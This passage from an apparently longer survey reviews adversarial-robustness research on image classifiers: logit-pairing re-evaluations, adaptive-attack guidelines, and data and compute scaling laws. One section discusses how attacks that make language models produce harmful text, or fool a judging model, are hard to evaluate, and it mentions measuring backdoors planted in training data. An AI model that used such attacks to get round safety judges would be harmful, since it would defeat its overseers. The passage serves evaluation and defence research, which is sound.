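In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested logit pairing combined with adversarial training on smaller datasets. They also tested two variants that Kannan and colleagues had promoted because they need hardly any extra compute. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

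The table gives their results at ε = 16 on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet. Google had released the model in the fourth row, and Mosbach and colleagues trained the others.

| Training | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, released model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
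| Half adversarial images | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, with logit pairing | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only adversarial images | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only adversarial images, with logit pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| *Gradient passes for the test* | *10,000* | *400,000* | *40 million* |

The released model ranked first under the short attack but below every adversarially trained model under the longest one. Logit pairing added 4.1 points when half the images were adversarial, but only 0.2 points when all of them were.

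These results also give some support to the suspicion that Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet baseline was weak partly because they mixed unaltered images into every batch. On Tiny ImageNet, removing the unaltered images raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%, although on CIFAR-10, training with and without them worked about equally well.

Against the released model, a single 400-step run accounted for most of the drop in accuracy and used a hundredth as many passes as the longest test. The MNIST tests needed far more passes. Logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy under the usual 40-step attack and 39.0% under 200 larger steps. Reducing this to 5.0% took 10,000 restarts, or 2 billion passes for 1,000 digits. Adversarial training of the same small network for 500 epochs takes about 1.2 billion passes. The attack needed more compute than adversarial training, the reverse of the usual pattern,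 because the attackers used brute force instead of designing an attack for the defence. This was practical on such a small network but would not have been on ImageNet.

### Compute, habit or skill

Google Brain had enough compute to test adversarial logit pairing properly. A 100-step attack on the whole ImageNet validation set would probably have exposed the problem, and by the earlier estimates it takes well under 1% of the compute that the training run used.

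A better explanation is that designers weren't in the habit of attacking their own defence in earnest. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after seeing the defence, to exploit its particular weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues made it the centre of their evaluation guidelines, and two of the nine authors, Goodfellow and Kurakin, had also co-written the logit pairing paper. Several of their checks would have caught the failures above:

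- Double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack doesn't succeed more often.
- Confirm that white-box attacks do better than black-box ones, and that iterative attacks do better than one-step attacks.
- Raise the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds on every image.
- Release the exact model behind the published figures, especially if other researchers would struggle to afford the training.

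"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) says that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8 should converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and it suggests at least 10 random starting points. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images from 10 starting points each would take at most 10 million passes, which one GPU could run overnight. The paper also warns that a useless defence could pass all of its tests.

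*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The designers had often carried out their own adaptive attacks badly, for example by reusing an attack built for a different defence.

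The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. In five of the thirteen cases, part of the problem was the quantity that the original attack maximised. If a high value doesn't reliably mean that the model makes a mistake, even a perfect optimiser can reach the maximum without fooling the model, and no amount of compute will help. The choice of optimiser and its settings, including the number of steps, also mattered in five cases. More compute might have helped there, but Tramèr and colleagues describe the overall problem as "methodological rather than technical".

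The scarcest resource seems to have been people who were good at breaking defences and willing to spend their time on it. Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-evaluated them. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the ICLR study, its erratum, the guidelines and the 2020 study, and such heavy dependence on one person suggests that the field had few capable evaluators.

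### Which defences get re-evaluated

None of these studies gives a failure rate for defences in general. Athalye and colleagues took every eligible paper from one conference, so they didn't pick easy targets, but the reviewers may have done so unintentionally, because a defence with an inflated score looks more impressive and is more likely to be accepted. Tramèr and colleagues wanted a variety of ideas, so when they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They did report every defence they had initially selected. Most defences were never re-examined, but adversarial logit pairing attracted attention because a famous laboratory had claimed a large improvement on the hardest dataset.

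Tramèr and colleagues stress that a broken defence may still contain a good idea. They claim only that the original tests didn't establish robustness.

A more serious gap for the question of compute is that case reports cover only finished projects. A group that abandoned a defence because it lacked the compute to train it left nothing to attack. Limited compute may even have led researchers towards the defences that failed, since random resizing or a new input encoding needs far fewer GPU-hours than PGD training on ImageNet. Cascade adversarial training used one-step attacks in its second round of training for efficiency, and Kannan and colleagues hoped that clean logit pairing would lead to defences that were "essentially free". These examples are suggestive, but nobody seems to have asked the designers of the broken defences what they would have tried with more GPUs.

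### Evaluation since the move to language models

Many of the same researchers now study large language models. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues argue that this shift has made defences harder to evaluate, while robustness to small image perturbations is still largely unsolved. An attacker on an image classifier may change the image only up to a fixed limit, and succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label. A typical attack on a language model tries to make it produce harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition and there is usually no limit on what the attacker may type. Researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

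Gradients are also less useful for text, because it changes by whole words or word fragments rather than in small steps. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people writing prompts by hand still found better attacks than automated methods. Doubling the number of steps in an automated attack is therefore a poor way to check whether a stronger attack exists. Many leading models are also available only through a company's interface, and the company may change them without notice, which would make it impossible to repeat the test.

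Rando and colleagues also consider the opposing view that the field is finally working on real security problems instead of an artificial one, and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that average behaviour may have improved but see little progress against determined attackers. Their evidence is case studies from six research areas, and they did not measure difficulty over time. Some of the difficulty comes from the problems researchers choose to study. Rando and colleagues recommend more work on narrower problems, such as attacks of a fixed length.

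Compute limits some of these evaluations more than it limited those of image classifiers. To measure the effect of a backdoor planted in the training data, a researcher should train two models, one with the tampered data and one without. Shafahi and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in 13 hours on one GPU, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

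## Later scaling studies: would more compute have produced robust models?

PGD training remained effective in the re-evaluations, but at ε = 8 the best CIFAR-10 model of 2017 still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. With more compute, a university group could have trained a larger network, trained for longer or used more images. Later studies of all three options give a rough idea of how much robustness the extra compute would have added.

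### Larger networks or more data

Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to be more robust. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, not just the images, and this takes a more complicated boundary. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew. They had already made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider than a standard ResNet, and they thought an even larger one would improve on its 45.8% robust accuracy.

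A year later, some of the same researchers proposed a different explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that the wide network classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of the test images. It therefore had enough capacity for the 50,000 training images, but its robustness did not carry over to new ones. The gap was small on MNIST.

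They then proved that robustness can require more data in a very simple setting. An input x has d values and belongs to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*},\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \lVert\theta^{*}\rVert_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\approx d^{1/4}$$

Each value is mostly noise, but there are so many of them that a single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with 1% error. To keep the error that low under attack, the number of examples n has to be much larger:

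$$\frac{c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every learning algorithm does barely better than guessing. The proof considers the best possible estimate of θ* from the n examples. If n is small, every value in this estimate is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from the input. A learner who has seen only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart. More compute can't overcome this limit, because the examples don't contain enough information.

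The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all 1 or −1. Rounding each value undoes any attack with ε below 1, so robustness no longer requires extra data. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels allowed robust training to work with far fewer images. The same layer made little difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

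### Half a million unlabelled images

The theorem implied that robustness requires extra training images, which looked expensive because people have to label them. In May 2019 two groups showed that most of the extra images don't need human labels. Robustness mainly requires the model to give the same answer when an image is changed slightly, and training can enforce that without the correct label.

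Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a method with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

They took 500,000 suitable pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The table compares their model with earlier ones at ε = 8. TRADES is a variant of PGD training that penalises the network for giving different outputs for an image and its attacked version.

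| Training | Extra images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial pretraining | ImageNet, labelled | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000, unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000, unlabelled | 96.4% | 0% |

Carmon and colleagues attribute their model's 7-point lead over TRADES directly to the unlabelled images. The last row shows that the images help only when combined with adversarial training. A fifth of the images gave about half the gain, which suggests diminishing returns, although the group had trouble tuning the settings for different amounts of data. On SVHN at ε = 4, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and restoring the true labels added only another 0.4 points.

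For the third row, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika trained a network adversarially on ImageNet and then adapted it to CIFAR-10 (*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 2019). They reported a gain of about 10 points over the previous best. An attack with 1,000 restarts later lowered the model's robust accuracy to 52.9%, measured on a tenth of the test set, so part of that gain came from a weak test.

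The other group to use unlabelled images was at DeepMind. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) kept only 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and reached 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 32.5% without the unlabelled images and 55.5% with all the labels. They describe this gain as over 95% of the possible improvement, though these figures give 94%. With images from the same Tiny Images collection, they raised the best result under a stronger attack from 52.6% to 56.3%.

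The two groups used nearly the same method at the same time, one at Stanford and Berkeley and the other at a company that presumably had far more compute. Carmon and colleagues judged the results comparable, although the two papers' headline figures come from different attacks. The images had been available for years, so researchers had mostly lacked the idea of using them this way. Compute still mattered somewhat, since one pass through 550,000 images takes 11 times as long as one through CIFAR-10. At Mądry and colleagues' speed and number of epochs, training on the larger set would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours.

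Carmon and colleagues supported the method with a proof that, in Schmidt and colleagues' setting, a robust classifier needs only as many labels as an ordinary one, as long as it gets enough unlabelled inputs. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple settings more data widens the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models. This doesn't contradict the gains in robust accuracy, but it means that more data won't necessarily eliminate the loss of ordinary accuracy in robust models.

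### Stopping early

Training for longer was the easiest way to spend extra compute, but too many epochs of PGD training make a model less robust. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) attributes this to overfitting, since the robust loss keeps falling on the training images while it rises on the test images. Ordinary networks rarely overfit this much. Keeping the weights from an earlier epoch cut one CIFAR-10 model's error under an ℓ2 attack from 31.1% to 28.4%.

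With early stopping, the original PGD method matched the best newer algorithms, so much of the apparent 10-point advantage of TRADES over PGD-7 in the table may have come from when each group stopped training. Early stopping saves compute, although testing each saved model under attack uses a small amount. A group that used more compute to train for more epochs would have lost robustness unless it checked for this decline during training.

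### Ten times the compute for about one point

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how much more compute could improve robustness. Under AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% six years later. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that the best models were often very large and came from industrial laboratories with big budgets, which suggests that compute had driven the progress.

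To test this, the group, mostly from universities, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models in more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The networks had between 36 and 266 million weights. The group also varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, the loss, the number of epochs, and whether training included a million synthetic images. They then took the best model at each level of compute and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\propto\;\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

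A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. With this exponent, ten times the compute raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. The exponent is rounded to one digit, so the gain could be from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues say that ordinary training benefits much more from extra compute.

The fit has several weaknesses, which the group partly acknowledges. It covers one small dataset and a hundredfold range of compute, with no repeated runs. A power law also has no upper limit, so it can't describe accuracy close to 100%. Most importantly, no run used more than a million synthetic images, however much compute it received, so the law mainly describes the effect of larger networks and longer training on limited data. The group's results suggest that extra images make compute more useful.

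They also failed to reproduce one of the best published models. They used the same network, loss, number of attack steps and number of synthetic images, and checked the original code, but reached 59.9% instead of 63.6%. According to their power law, closing this gap with compute alone would take several hundred times as much compute. Small details of the training recipe, some apparently unknown, mattered more than any compute budget a university could have afforded.

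### A formula with a floor

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) increased the amount of training data along with the size of the network. Working at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they carried out 238 training runs totalling more than 10²² FLOPs. For the main fits, they trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Each network was trained on nearly every image only once.

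The images came from seven versions of image generators, and their quality varied widely. Bartoldson and colleagues measured it by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. For perfect images, their main formula gives the loss under attack as

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last is a floor that no amount of compute removes. With imperfect images, the floor rises to 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16, and the constant in the second term changes too.

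They fitted most of the formula to 40 runs with the best generator, and then fitted the effect of image quality to runs with three others. It also predicted the losses for two generators that they had left out. A second fit, a straight line, converts loss to accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

At the floor of 0.48 this gives 90%, which is the predicted plateau.

Training compute is about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs. With 10 attack steps per image and the TRADES loss, training needs about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training. This ratio of 9 is lower than the 11 that the K + 1 rule gives, because the attack steps don't compute gradients for the weights.

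The formula also implies that, as the compute budget increases, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size and reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.7%. Their best model, which had 366 million weights, reached 73.7% after training on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. Training it took over 10²¹ FLOPs.

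### How firm is the 90% plateau?

The plateau is for an unlimited supply of perfect images. With the best generator in the study (FID 1.65), the same formula levels off at about 84%.

The predicted loss also depends on the shape of the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three shapes, and each gives a predicted loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of their best model, with a generator whose FID is 1.76. The last column converts these losses using their straight-line fit.

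| Fitted form | Does it have a floor? | Predicted loss | Implied robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law through the best runs | No | 0.50 | 88% |
| Main formula | Yes | 0.61 | 80% |
| Formula in which poor images limit the benefit of more data | Yes | 0.63 | 79% |

They describe the three sets of results as similar, but the gap between 79% and 88% is more than twice their record-breaking model's gain over the previous record holder. The formula produces a plateau only if it includes a floor, so the evidence for a plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. The conversion to accuracy adds more uncertainty, because it extends a straight line far beyond any model they trained.

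Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. This estimate is even less certain, because the curve is almost flat there and a tiny change in the floor would shift the estimate by many orders of magnitude. Their practical conclusion is much safer, since all three forms predict that several thousand times more compute would still leave at least a tenth of the test images misclassified under attack.

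### Images that no longer show their label

Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled the 73.7% model on 2,629 test images. Three people classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they either no longer showed the labelled object or showed a convincing object of the wrong class. Excluding these images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5% and average human accuracy to 96.5%.

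All three raters belonged to the research team. They also made mistakes on the original images, and the reported averages imply that these account for roughly a third of their shortfall from 100%. The attack therefore caused less of the shortfall than the 90.5% suggests, and the close match between that figure and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. Still, the examples strongly suggest that ε = 8 sometimes changes what a small picture shows. This matters little for results from before 2020, when robust accuracy was far below any such limit.

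### What a larger budget could have bought in 2017

The formula gives a rough estimate of what compute alone could have done. Mądry and colleagues' training run took roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. This assumes that a gradient pass takes as much compute as three forward passes, and that each forward pass takes slightly more than the 10.5 billion FLOPs that Debenedetti and colleagues measured for a similar network. The next table applies the main formula to the best generator, with the ideal balance of network size and data.

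| Compute relative to the 2017 run | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same | 63% |
| 10 times | 68% |
| 100 times | 72% |
| 1,000 times | 75% |
| Unlimited | 84% |

The 2017 model reached 46%. At the same compute, later data and training methods would therefore add about 17 points, and a hundredfold increase in compute would add another 9. The 17-point estimate is probably somewhat too high. Under the formula, the best network has only about 12 million weights and is trained on 33 million images, but small networks trained on that much good data did worse than the formula predicts. The test attack is also about a point weaker than AutoAttack. The result is still plausible, because Carmon and colleagues measured 62.5% in 2019 under a similar attack.

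Even the 9 points could not have been achieved in 2017, because they depend on image generators from 2022 and 2023. With poorer images, extra compute stops helping much sooner, and at an FID of 14 the formula levels off at about 70%. Without any extra images, a larger budget would have gone into a network that already fitted its training set, or into longer training that could reduce its robustness.

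A hundred runs like the one in 2017 would have taken about 9,000 GPU-hours, roughly what a company laboratory used for a single ImageNet run. Companies had enough compute for the experiment on CIFAR-10, but DeepMind's improved record in 2019 was 56.3% robust accuracy. Given the methods and images of the time, a plausible guess is that a hundred times more compute would have added a few points to the best academic models' scores.

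This estimate covers only larger versions of known methods. A group that could run more experiments might also have discovered early stopping or the value of unlabelled images sooner, and a scaling law can't measure that.

### The best models since 2024

The record on CIFAR-10 seems to have moved little since Bartoldson and colleagues' model. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, and its 98 CIFAR-10 models for ε = 8 date from 2018 to 2024. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) calls robustness unsolved even on CIFAR-10. It examines using compute to let a model that handles both images and text reason for longer before it answers. Earlier work had found that longer reasoning loses its effect as a defence when the attack is on images. The paper argues that it can help if the model is already fairly robust, so adversarial training remains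 part of the solution.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger language models aren't consistently more robust either, although they are usually more accurate.

On ImageNet, the leading models use newer and larger networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies several of them, including ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which were trained for 300 epochs with PGD-3 at ε = 4. Each model needed about 1.5 billion gradient passes, a third as many as Xie and colleagues' PGD-30 run, but each pass takes much more computation because the networks are so large. The total computation is probably of the same order as in the company runs of 2018. The leaderboard ranks ImageNet models at ε = 4, the perturbation limit that Shafahi and colleagues used on their four-GPU workstation, rather than the ε = 16 for which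 the companies had needed their clusters.
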